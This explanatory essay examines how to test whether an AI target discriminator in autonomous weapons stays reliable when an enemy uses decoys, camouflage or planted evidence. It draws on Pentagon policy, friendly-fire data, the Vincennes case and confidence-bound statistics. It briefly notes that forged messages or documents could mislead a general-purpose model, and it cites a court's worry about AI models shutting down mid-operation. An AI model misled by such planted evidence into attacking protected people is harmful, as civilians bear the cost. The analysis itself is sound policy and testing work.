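# What evidence could show that an AI target discriminator is reliable enough under deception

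## The promise, the system and the claim to be proved

A target discriminator is the part of a weapon system that classifies a detected object as a lawful target, a non-target or a decoy (an object or signal that an enemy has made to pass for a target). It consists of software and the sensors that feed it. Where a soldier makes the final choice, the discriminator's output is only advice. In a fully autonomous weapon, no person checks that output, so the weapon acts on any mistakes. Armies have long used dummy tanks, netting and false radio traffic to fool the people who pick targets, and they will try the same on software. How to show beforehand that the software will be reliable under such deception is a question for statisticians and weapons testers as much as for computer scientists.

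The dispute became public in February 2026. Anthropic had been supplying its Claude AI models to the US Department of War. The Department of Defense has used that as a secondary name since an executive order of September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Department wanted Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

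### The refusal and its two conditions

The two exclusions rest on different grounds. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and no test result would change that. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that pick and attack their targets with no human involved, "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The refusal on weapons is therefore a capability-conditioned commitment, meaning a promise not to allow a use until a system has shown that it can handle that use safely.

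Amodei added a second, separate condition. He said that without proper oversight such weapons cannot be relied on for the judgment that trained troops exercise, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today". He did not describe the guardrails, but presumably they include rules about who may switch the weapon on, who can stop it and who answers for the result. A discriminator with an excellent test record would meet the first condition but would not supply these guardrails, so evidence about reliability could remove only one of the company's two reasons.

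Amodei did not say what evidence would establish even that much. He named no error rate, test or tester, and he did not mention decoys or any other enemy deception. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted. This is the company's account of a negotiation that was then going badly. A letter written a day before an ultimatum ran out could hardly be expected to set a technical standard. But without one, the company could keep refusing whatever the results, or give in on weak results, and the Department cannot know what it would have to show.

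The dispute has since gone through two courts. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's views, and that an appeals panel in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) discussed the petition's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* The Pentagon had meanwhile planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads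 off Anthropic by October*. The litigation concerns procurement law and retaliation, so it is unlikely to provide a reliability standard. The appeals majority did consider reliability, but it raised the opposite concern, about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

### How a discriminator reaches a decision

A drone watching a road might carry an ordinary camera and a thermal imager. In the first step, sensing, the camera turns light into a grid of pixels and the imager does the same with heat. A radar would record echoes, with their distance and speed. Later steps cannot recover anything the sensors fail to register.

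The next stage is detection, in which an algorithm marks patches that stand out from the background, such as a warm, box-shaped object at the edge of a wood, without yet identifying them. Classification then gives the object a score for each kind of thing it might be, such as a tank, lorry, bus or dummy tank. The scores are never certain, so the designers need a decision threshold. If the tank score is above the threshold, the system treats the object as a target. The final stage is engagement, when the weapon commits to an attack. Some weapons keep checking the target during the approach and can still break off, but others cannot.

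An enemy can attack whichever step is easiest to defeat, so the system can fail even if its other steps are excellent. The enemy can cover a tank with a net to hinder detection, or use a good dummy to mislead classification.

Two kinds of system can do the classifying. The first is a specialised classifier, which engineers train on labelled examples from one kind of sensor, such as thermal images of vehicles. It accepts only that kind of input and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. In normal operation, the same image always gets the same scores. Testers can run it on a million stored images overnight, and the threshold is a number in a file that someone can read and change.

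A general-purpose model such as Claude takes in text, pictures and documents of nearly any kind and writes an answer. It can use information that an image classifier cannot take in, such as a report that a clinic moved into the building yesterday, the rules of engagement, or the direction the convoy came from. This helps against deception, since the surroundings of a plywood tank often show that it is fake (there are no track marks leading up to it, for example). But the threshold is no longer set in one place. It depends on the wording of the instructions and on how the model gets from the evidence to a verdict, and a change of wording can change the answer. Testers also have no closed set of inputs to sample from. And the enemy can forge more kinds of evidence, because a false message or a planted document may now deceive the model as a decoy would.

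Amodei's sentence was about general-purpose models. A specialised seeker's good record would therefore not address it, and poor results from Claude would be weak evidence about the seeker. A general-purpose model also need not run on board a missile to count as a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software which "fuses sensor feeds, selects targets, and decides when and what to strike" is a weapon system in its own right. On that view, testing should cover the whole chain of software, wherever it runs.

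### Three errors and one threshold

A discriminator can make three kinds of error that matter here. A false engagement is an attack on something that is not a lawful target, whether civilian, friendly or protected. A wasted engagement is an attack on a decoy, which harms nobody but uses up a weapon and may reveal the attacker's position. A missed target is a real target that the discriminator rejects or fails to detect.

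The Department uses a broader term, "unintended engagement", for force used against persons or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Read literally, this covers both a missile fired at a plywood decoy tank and one that hits a bus. The two errors call for very different tolerances, so it helps to distinguish them.

Raising the threshold reduces attacks on civilian vehicles and decoys but causes the weapon to miss more real targets. In an invented example, each object gets a single score for how target-like it is, and the weapon attacks everything that scores above the threshold. The scores for each type of object follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for civilian vehicles, 2 for decoys and 3 for real targets. The area holds 10,000 civilian vehicles, 100 decoys and 100 real targets.

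| Threshold | Missed targets (of 100) | Wasted engagements (of 100 decoys) | False engagements (of 10,000 civilian vehicles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 69 | 668 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| 3.5 | 69 | 7 | 2 |

Raising the threshold reduces attacks on civilian vehicles and decoys but lets more targets go, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a better discriminator, one that moves the curves further apart, can reduce all three errors at once. High overall accuracy can also be misleading. At a threshold of 2.5, shown in the middle row, the system sorts almost 99 per cent of the 10,200 objects correctly but still attacks nearly as many civilian vehicles (62) as real targets (69).

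A low rate of false engagements does not by itself show that a discriminator is reliable, because a weapon that never fires has a rate of zero. The glossary of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly excludes doing so "by never engaging targets". A claim about reliability therefore needs a limit on missed targets as well as on false engagements.

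### What deception aims at

Deception can be sorted by the error it is meant to cause.

Camouflage, in the broad sense, is any measure that makes a target look like background or like a non-target, so that the discriminator misses it. Nets, smoke, heat shielding and parking under trees make a target look like background. Other measures make a target look protected. The sensors still detect a missile launcher, for example, but it resembles a delivery lorry or carries the markings of an ambulance (which the law of war forbids).

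A decoy in the strict sense is a false target meant to make the attacker waste an engagement. It can be anything from an inflatable rocket launcher to a transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar.

The nastiest form makes a protected object look like a target in order to cause a false engagement. Someone might fix a military transmitter to a civilian bus, or send false identification signals so that a friendly aircraft appears hostile. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a letter to Hegseth in which Senator Ruben Gallego gave a reason an enemy might do this, even though it destroys nothing of military value to the attacker. He wrote that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in a host country after one bad incident, and that this raises the risk of incidents deliberately triggered by "foreign adversarial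 manipulation of hastily fielded systems".

Deception meant only to hide targets can also cause attacks on civilians, because of how the weapon's users respond to it. In the invented example, suppose that good camouflage lowers the average score of real targets from 3 to 1. At a threshold of 2.5, the weapon now misses 93 targets in 100 instead of 31. The commander will want to restore the old miss rate and can do so by lowering the threshold to 0.5, but the weapon will then attack about 3,085 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles. False ambulance markings can have a similar effect, because a discriminator retuned to see through them will shoot at more real ambulances. A test that holds the threshold fixed would not detect these additional attacks.

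How an enemy can deceive the discriminator depends on what it knows, can do and can afford. A threat model lists these, including, for example, whether the enemy has captured one of the weapons and whether it can test its decoys against a copy a thousand times before the war. An adaptive adversary studies the system and changes its methods in response, which makes it much harder to test against than one that keeps using the same netting.

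### The Pentagon's standard

The US military has had a written standard for the reliability of autonomous weapons since 2012. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), that year's version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, states that testing and training "will ensure" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

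The rewrite, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed the promise. The same measures now "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The significance of the edit should not be overstated, since Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new text, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and the chapter on testing still uses the words "to ensure". But the new wording is more accurate, because trials can provide a measurable degree of confidence, while no finite set of them can ensure how a weapon will behave against an opponent who has not yet decided what to do.

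The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but does not set a threshold itself. Before formal development, reviewers must check that there are plans to test to "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. That requirement is sensible, but it leaves the standard almost entirely open. The directive also doesn't define which countermeasures are "realistic and practicable", so somebody has to decide which tricks the threat model includes.

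The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a developer cannot discount a failure because an enemy fooled the weapon. A modified version of an approved weapon also needs a new senior review if the countermeasures expected against it differ substantially from those in the original approval. New enemy methods alone do not trigger such a review for an unmodified weapon. Some weapons, such as operator-supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

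On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Department 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The directive's definitions were already in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wanted only an update, while CSIS wanted the definition broadened to cover targeting software. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to have become public since. The 2023 wording is therefore still the one to work from, though a replacement may be close or may already exist unannounced. A Senate bill would write some of the existing testing rules into law, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes.

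The same memorandum made a refusal like Anthropic's riskier. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A company that wants to hold out for evidence would benefit from being able to specify what evidence it needs.

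### The claim in testable form

No trial could refute a claim phrased as "not reliable enough" or "sufficient confidence." To be refutable, a claim has to specify five things.

> With confidence 1 − α, the discriminator's rate of false engagements is at most p for a period D, under operating conditions C and against an adversary limited to threat model T.

The operating conditions C are the mix of places, weather, objects and enemy behaviour in which the weapon will operate. A rate measured in a desert may not hold in a town. T is the threat model, and it belongs in the claim because the same discriminator can have different rates against an enemy with paint and an enemy with a captured copy of the software.

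The rate p needs a stated denominator, because false engagements per attack, per object examined and per hour of flight are different quantities. In the example above, with the threshold at 2.5, the weapon attacks 0.6 per cent of the civilian vehicles, yet civilian vehicles make up 38 per cent of everything it attacks (62 of 162). Both figures are correct, so a supplier could quote the first and a critic the second. Testing cannot settle how small p should be or whose performance to compare it with, because those are choices about acceptable harm.

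The claim needs a confidence level because testers observe only a sample. They use the results to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with those results at the stated confidence. The system passes if that bound is no higher than p. At 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05), a system whose true failure rate is above p would pass at most one time in twenty, provided that the trials resemble the conditions and the adversary in the claim. That condition matters a great deal when the adversary is free to choose how to deceive the system. The claim is limited to a period D because software changes and adversaries learn.

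With the blanks filled and a limit on missed targets added, the claim might read as follows (the figures are placeholders). The weapon is used from April to September 2027, over open farmland by day, against an opponent who can buy commercial decoys and has watched the weapon in use but has never held one. Under those conditions, no more than 1 attack in 1,000 hits anything civilian, friendly or protected, and the weapon misses no more than 3 real targets in 10, both with 95 per cent confidence.

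## How low the error rate must be, and compared with what

The limit of 1 false engagement in 1,000 attacks in the sample claim was a placeholder. To replace it, an authority could fix a maximum rate, require the weapon to do no worse than trained people at the same task, or set a stricter limit where one error would do more harm. These methods can give very different answers for the same weapon, and they require different measurements.

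### Three ways to set the bar

A fixed cap on the error rate is the easiest standard to write into a contract, and testers need to measure only the weapon's own errors. But the cap is arbitrary, and the number of errors it allows depends on how often the weapon fires. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of their campaign against Iran, with AI tools helping to generate and prioritise them. At that volume, a weapon that just met a cap of 1 in 1,000 would have made about 13 false engagements. A cap also ignores the error rate of the crews that the weapon would replace. If those crews make 5 such errors in 1,000 attacks, a cap of 1 in 1,000 would leave civilians worse off by rejecting a weapon that makes 2.

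A comparison with people avoids that problem. A Senate text takes this approach and would allow autonomous systems that prove safer than supervised ones. The trial must give people and the machine the same scenes, sensor data, time limits and enemy tricks, and testers must also count the targets each misses. One weakness of the comparison is that poor human performance sets a low standard. Another is that different things fool people and machines. A machine might recognize a plywood tank as a decoy when every gunner is fooled, then attack a school bus that every gunner would recognize.

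The limit on errors can be scaled to the harm each one would do. Suppose the authority will accept, on average, one civilian death from mistaken identity per 1,000 attacks. The weapon may then hit a lorry carrying only its driver once in 1,000 attacks, a bus with 40 people aboard once in 40,000, and an airliner with 290 aboard once in 290,000. The limit on wasted engagements depends on the price of the missile. Testers need a separate error rate for each kind of object and an estimate of the harm from each error, including political harm such as the loss of bases that Senator Gallego warned about. The strictest limits apply to the rarest objects, for which testers will have the least data.

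Missed targets also lead to deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, includes a graph showing that as precautions tighten, losses to friendly fire fall but losses to the enemy rise, and past some point total losses increase. The graph is a sketch without data, so it cannot show where that point lies.

Decision theory turns the trade-off into a firing rule. Let *h* be the harm from striking a non-target, *m* the harm from letting a real target go, and *q* the probability that the object is a target. Attacking has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*h*, and holding fire has an expected harm of *qm*. Attacking therefore has the lower expected harm only when *q* is greater than *h* / (*h* + *m*). If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the weapon should fire only when the object is more than 99 per cent likely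 to be a target. Somebody still has to choose that ratio by weighing a civilian's life against a military loss, and few officials will want to take responsibility for that judgement.

### One device in two places

The probability *q* depends on the surroundings as well as on the discriminator. A discriminator might detect 95 per cent of real targets and wrongly attack 0.1 per cent of other vehicles. The table shows what happens when it examines a million vehicles on a road where 1 in 1,000 is a target, and a million near a front line where 1 in 10 is a target.

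| | 1 target per 1,000 vehicles | 1 target per 10 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets present | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Real targets attacked | 950 | 95,000 |
| Other vehicles attacked | 999 | 900 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 51% | 0.9% |

On the first road, about half of all engagements are wrong because the device encounters so many vehicles that it should leave alone, even though it wrongly attacks only 1 in 1,000 of them. Near the front line, fewer than 1 in 100 engagements is wrong. The same device, with the same software and settings, therefore fails the 99 per cent rule on the first road and narrowly passes it near the front line.

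If a fraction π of the vehicles are targets, and the device detects a share *d* of those and wrongly attacks a share *f* of the rest, then the wrong share of attacks is (1 − π)*f* / [(1 − π)*f* + π*d*]. To bring that share down to the placeholder of 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 9,500 near the front line, but about 1 in a million on the civilian road. A supplier's detection and false-alarm rates are therefore not enough to judge whether a weapon is reliable enough, because the answer also depends on the density of targets. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* reaches a similar view through philosophical argument. It treats reliability assessments as "contextual guides" to particular uses, which are less likely to support a blanket verdict on a weapon.

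### How often trained people get it wrong

A comparison with people needs a human error rate, and the available figures, some of which come from experiments, are poor. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) had subjects play a foot soldier in a computer simulation and shoot only at enemy figures. Friends and enemies differed in uniform, equipment and behaviour, and in some blocks of trials the experimenters made those cues uncertain. The subjects stayed equally good at telling friend from foe, but their threshold for firing changed. They were slightly readier to shoot when the enemies' cues were uncertain, and much more reluctant when the friends' cues were uncertain. Their rate of hits on enemies changed, but their rate of shots at friends did not. A trial that compares people with a machine should allow for people adjusting their threshold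 as they go, which the machine may not do.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes a live-fire experiment. Twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that let through varying amounts of light, and their rifles carried an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the aid had the larger effect. Neither significantly affected how many threats they missed. The human error rate used as a benchmark thus depends heavily on people's equipment. The error rates from such experiments also can't be applied directly to a battlefield, because the experimenters chose how many friendly targets would appear.

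The US Army's National Training Center in California gives something closer to a field rate. Units there fight mock battles with lasers, and computers log the hits. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, friendly direct fire caused at least 1 per cent of the visiting units' vehicle losses, and 3.6 per cent of artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of the artillery missions hit anything, so roughly one in ten of the missions that hit something hit friendly forces.

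Most surviving data from real wars give the share of an army's casualties that its own side caused. Every detailed survey that the Office of Technology Assessment found put this share far above the 2 per cent that military writers had long used as a rule of thumb. According to autopsies from the Bougainville campaign of 1944, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of the deaths. In Vietnam, just four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to the American side caused 11 per cent of US casualties. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle. Investigators often depended on luck to identify friendly fire. The crew of the cruiser *Atlanta* learned from green dye in the shells that another American ship had hit them 19 times.

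Other estimates of the share of casualties caused by friendly fire vary widely. Stars and Stripes' *US military wants to stop friendly fire* (2003) cites a study that put it at 10 to 15 per cent for American forces in twentieth-century wars. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025) quotes a Canadian wartime study that attributed between 7 and 21 per cent of Allied casualties in one operation to friendly artillery. Bryant and Smith cite a share of nearly 80 per cent for British forces in 1991. An army that loses few people to the enemy can have a high share even if it seldom fires on its own side.

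These shares are also the wrong quantity for setting an acceptable error rate, because they describe who caused an army's losses and don't directly measure how often its attacks go wrong. The 107 American friendly-fire casualties of 1991 were 17 per cent of US battle casualties, but if American forces inflicted, say, 20,000 casualties on the Iraqis, those 107 were about half of one per cent of everyone they hit. Misidentification was the main cause of only 26 per cent of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam that the Office of Technology Assessment describes, while poor coordination accounted for 45 per cent, so even a perfect classifier might have prevented only a minority of them. All of these figures concern soldiers hit by their own side, and none gives the rate that matters most here, which is how often attacks hit civilians mistaken for fighters.

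Soldiers in these wars sometimes faced deliberate deception. In January 1945, German tanks fired on the leading American battalion just as American artillery opened fire before an attack on the town of Osheim. The Americans believed their own shells were falling short and halted the barrage. Their division later adopted a rule of finishing planned barrages regardless of what forward units reported, and the Office of Technology Assessment thinks this rule may have contributed to later friendly fire. But the surveys did not record which casualties resulted from enemy deception, so they cannot be used to calculate a human error rate under deception.

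### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it fired two missiles at an aircraft its crew took for an F-14 fighter. The aircraft was an Iran Air Airbus flying to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that leaked findings from the Navy's investigation blamed the crew and cleared Aegis, the ship's radar and computer system.

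In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the USS Vincennes' sensor data were accurate. The Airbus was climbing, but an operator reported that it was descending, and three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The crew had also picked up an identification code associated with Iranian F-14s, which may have come from a different aircraft. The captain had less than five minutes to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the investigating admiral thought stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, at least one other US ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly.

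A machine would probably have read the altitude correctly, but the chairman thought it unlikely that the misreading had decided the outcome, given the other uncertainties and the very short time left. He thought the F-14 label had made little difference either, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Better classification would have helped only if it had produced positive evidence that the aircraft was an airliner and the captain had been willing to believe it.

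The airliner was in a civilian air corridor and was sending a signal that civilian aircraft use. The chairman gave both facts little weight because an attacker could use either as a disguise. Nobody was trying to deceive the *Vincennes* with a false airliner, but the possibility made the evidence from the real one less convincing. A machine trained to discount such evidence would also have trouble recognizing a real airliner.

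One disaster is not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted the airliners that warships in the Gulf correctly left alone. It also does not show that people are the weak point in general, since the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had automatically misclassified them.

### Equal averages, unequal risks

Even with a good human baseline, a machine that matched it on average could be far more dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 human crews each make one attack a day, and that each attack has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a false engagement. They would average one false engagement a day, and a day with ten or more would come about once in 25,000 years. If 1,000 copies of one model replace the crews, and the model errs only under an unusual combination of light and markings that occurs on one day in 1,000, every copy makes the same mistake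 on that day. The average is still one false engagement a day, but all 1,000 happen on the same day.

An enemy who discovers the combination will create it deliberately. A trick that fools one copy should fool the others in the same conditions, and the enemy can keep using it until somebody notices. Real fleets would fall between these extremes, since weapons see different scenes from different angles. Human crews also share errors, through common training or, as perhaps happened on the *Vincennes*, by listening to one another.

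An error in shared software can affect a whole fleet. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, reports that Waymo had to recall all its self-driving cars because they kept going around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States. The fault injured nobody, and no enemy was exploiting it. One correction can repair every copy of the software, but it will not help a missile already in flight. A limit on the average error rate therefore needs a second limit on how many weapons with the same model may operate before someone has checked the first results.

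An average error rate can also hide who bears the risk. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that mistakes heavy construction vehicles for armour. If such vehicles make up 1 per cent of civilian traffic and account for all the false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent across all civilian vehicles means a rate of 10 per cent for construction vehicles and their drivers.

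### What the law requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, and many of them also bind states as customary law. Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires parties to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. When in doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian under Article 50, and Article 52 extends the presumption to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this review must come before anyone uses the weapon. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

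None of these rules specifies an error rate. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* calls the elements of the principles "relatively indeterminate". What is feasible depends on the time and equipment available. The lawfulness of a particular attack also depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known, so an honest mistake may be lawful, but a careless attack is unlawful even if it happens to hit a tank. The rule on doubt must allow some doubt, or nobody could ever fire, but it does not specify how much. Still, the base-rate example shows that the law must rule out some error rates. On the civilian road, the vehicles that the device attacks are slightly more likely to be civilian than military, and a commander who knew that could hardly claim to have resolved the doubt.

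*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, holds that the legal definitions of a military objective and a combatant "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". It concludes that, because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit, the user must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active. This requires the user to understand how the system reacts to spoofing and other deception. Activating a weapon that targets troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it.

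*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* disputes this reading and argues that the law regulates attacks and only rarely prohibits a weapon in itself. In its example, an enemy headquarters in a city has up to ten civilian staff inside. A precision bomb would kill all of them, while an armed drone that recognises uniforms and rifles would kill three to five, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The paper argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be lawful too, and that choosing the bomb would breach the duty to minimise civilian harm.

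The example is a useful warning against judging a weapon by its rate of false engagements alone. However, it assumes that the attacker knows beforehand how many people the drone will mistake for targets, and the enemy would try to make that forecast wrong. It also treats a civilian targeted by the drone as equivalent to one killed by a blast aimed at the building, which many critics would not accept.

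### Whether reliability is the right question

Some critics would not accept such weapons at any error rate. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. The Pentagon's directive rejects avoiding errors by never engaging targets, but Human Rights Watch might consider never engaging exactly right for these weapons.

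In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that nearly all such critiques rest on the fact that machines are not human. He disputes both the moral claim that only someone who can suffer and risk sacrifice may decide to kill, and the practical claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack understanding and compassion. Evidence could bear on the practical claim. For example, Human Rights Watch says in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that autonomous weapons cannot understand subtle clues to human intentions, and testers could check whether that is true of a given system. They could not test whether it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide to kill, or who ought to answer for its mistakes. Someone who objects on those grounds can consistently ignore every test result, but Anthropic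 cannot, because it gave unreliability as a reason for its refusal.

How far the objection applies depends on the target. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, partly because a sensor may not distinguish a soldier who is surrendering from one preparing to shoot. For weapons aimed at objects, it recommends restrictions, including limiting them to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and to places without civilians. Within those restrictions, the error rate still matters. Supporters and opponents more or less agree about weapons that keep learning in use. Lundgren and Wood (2026) write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such weapons almost certainly cannot undergo the necessary testing, and the ICRC considers them likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

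Shoker and Dorsey, writing in August 2026, accept that reliability matters but think the model should be tested together with its data, its operators, the command structure and the tempo of operations. Their main concern is software that recommends targets to people, and they cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target. A human check that short may add little. A fully autonomous weapon has no operator at the moment of attack, but people still decide where to send it and how many to launch, and the base-rate example shows how much the choice of location matters. Testing the model alone is still worthwhile because it can rule out bad models with little effort, though a good result would not justify using the weapon. The human benchmark also depends on operating conditions, since a crew with 20 seconds per target will have a different error rate from a crew with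 20 minutes.

Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who now studies autonomous systems, draws her evidence from self-driving cars. About half the crashes in the 2023 California data involved a possible false detection, typically with a car braking for an obstacle that was not there and being hit from behind. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by others. Developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together made up 17 per cent. She concludes that weapons need extensive physical testing, because simulation may never reveal such faults, and that a ban is impractical because the same AI has so many civilian uses.

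These are shares of crashes, so like the friendly-fire figures they do not show how often the cars fail. Other drivers were also not trying to cause the errors. Her case against generative models is weaker now because it relies on tests of GPT-4, a model several generations old. But the crash data expose a practical problem with any of the three bars. If an authority had set limits for the failures the developers expected, those limits would have covered about one crash in six.

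## What test results can prove about rare failures

Suppose an authority adopts the limit in the sample claim, that no more than 1 attack in 1,000 may be a false engagement. Completing 100 test attacks without an error is weak evidence that a weapon meets this limit. A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 100, ten times the limit, would still complete 100 attacks without an error more than a third of the time.

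### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let *p* be the true chance that any one attack is a false engagement. If every attack carries the same chance and the attacks are independent of one another, the probability that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, a weapon exactly at the limit should have only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record, so the testers solve

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

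The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Limit to prove at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
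| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 77,535 |

The last two columns use the exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It finds the highest *p* at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 5 per cent of the time. For one failure, the equation is (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05. A single failure in 2,995 trials raises the upper bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 632. It also leaves the true rate very uncertain, because the two-sided 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 538.

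Testers have to fix the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance. Otherwise, a developer whose weapon fails once will be tempted to run another 1,747 trials and claim the figure in the second column. This is cheating, though perhaps unwitting, because it gives a weapon exactly at the limit a second chance to pass and raises its overall chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. Further extensions would raise it more.

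A test that permits no failures can also reject good weapons. A weapon that errs only once in 10,000 attacks, ten times better than required, would still fail the 2,995-trial test about a quarter of the time. With 7,752 trials and up to three failures allowed, the same weapon would pass 99 per cent of the time, but the developer would have to run 4,757 more trials.

Common errors take far fewer trials to measure. If the weapon misses 20 of 100 real targets, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 28 per cent, which already meets the sample claim's limit of 3 in 10. For the limits scaled to harm, showing that a weapon hits a full bus no more than once in 40,000 attacks would take about 120,000 test attacks without such an error, and showing that it meets the airliner limit of 1 in 290,000 would take about 869,000. Buses and airliners would also have to appear as often in the trials as they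 will in use.

### Why 3,000 images are not 3,000 trials

Many armies that could not afford 2,995 test attacks could still collect 3,000 images. Suppose a drone films 100 scenes, testers take 30 images from each, and the discriminator makes no errors. The developer then claims an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the error rate.

The 30 images of a scene show the same vehicle in the same light against the same trees. If the discriminator gets the first one right, it will probably get the others right too, so they add little. Statisticians measure this likeness with a within-scene correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results from one scene are no more alike than results from different scenes, and 1 if all the images of a scene succeed or fail together. With *m* images per scene, the effective number of independent trials is roughly

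> *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 15.5 and the 3,000 images are equivalent to about 194 independent trials. The bound rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, or 1 in 65. More images of the same scenes would hardly help, because with this correlation 100 scenes can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent trials. Spreading the 3,000 images over 200 scenes would nearly double the effective sample, to 375. Scenes can also resemble one another, since a hundred filmed at one range in one week may share the same dust and the same six lorries.

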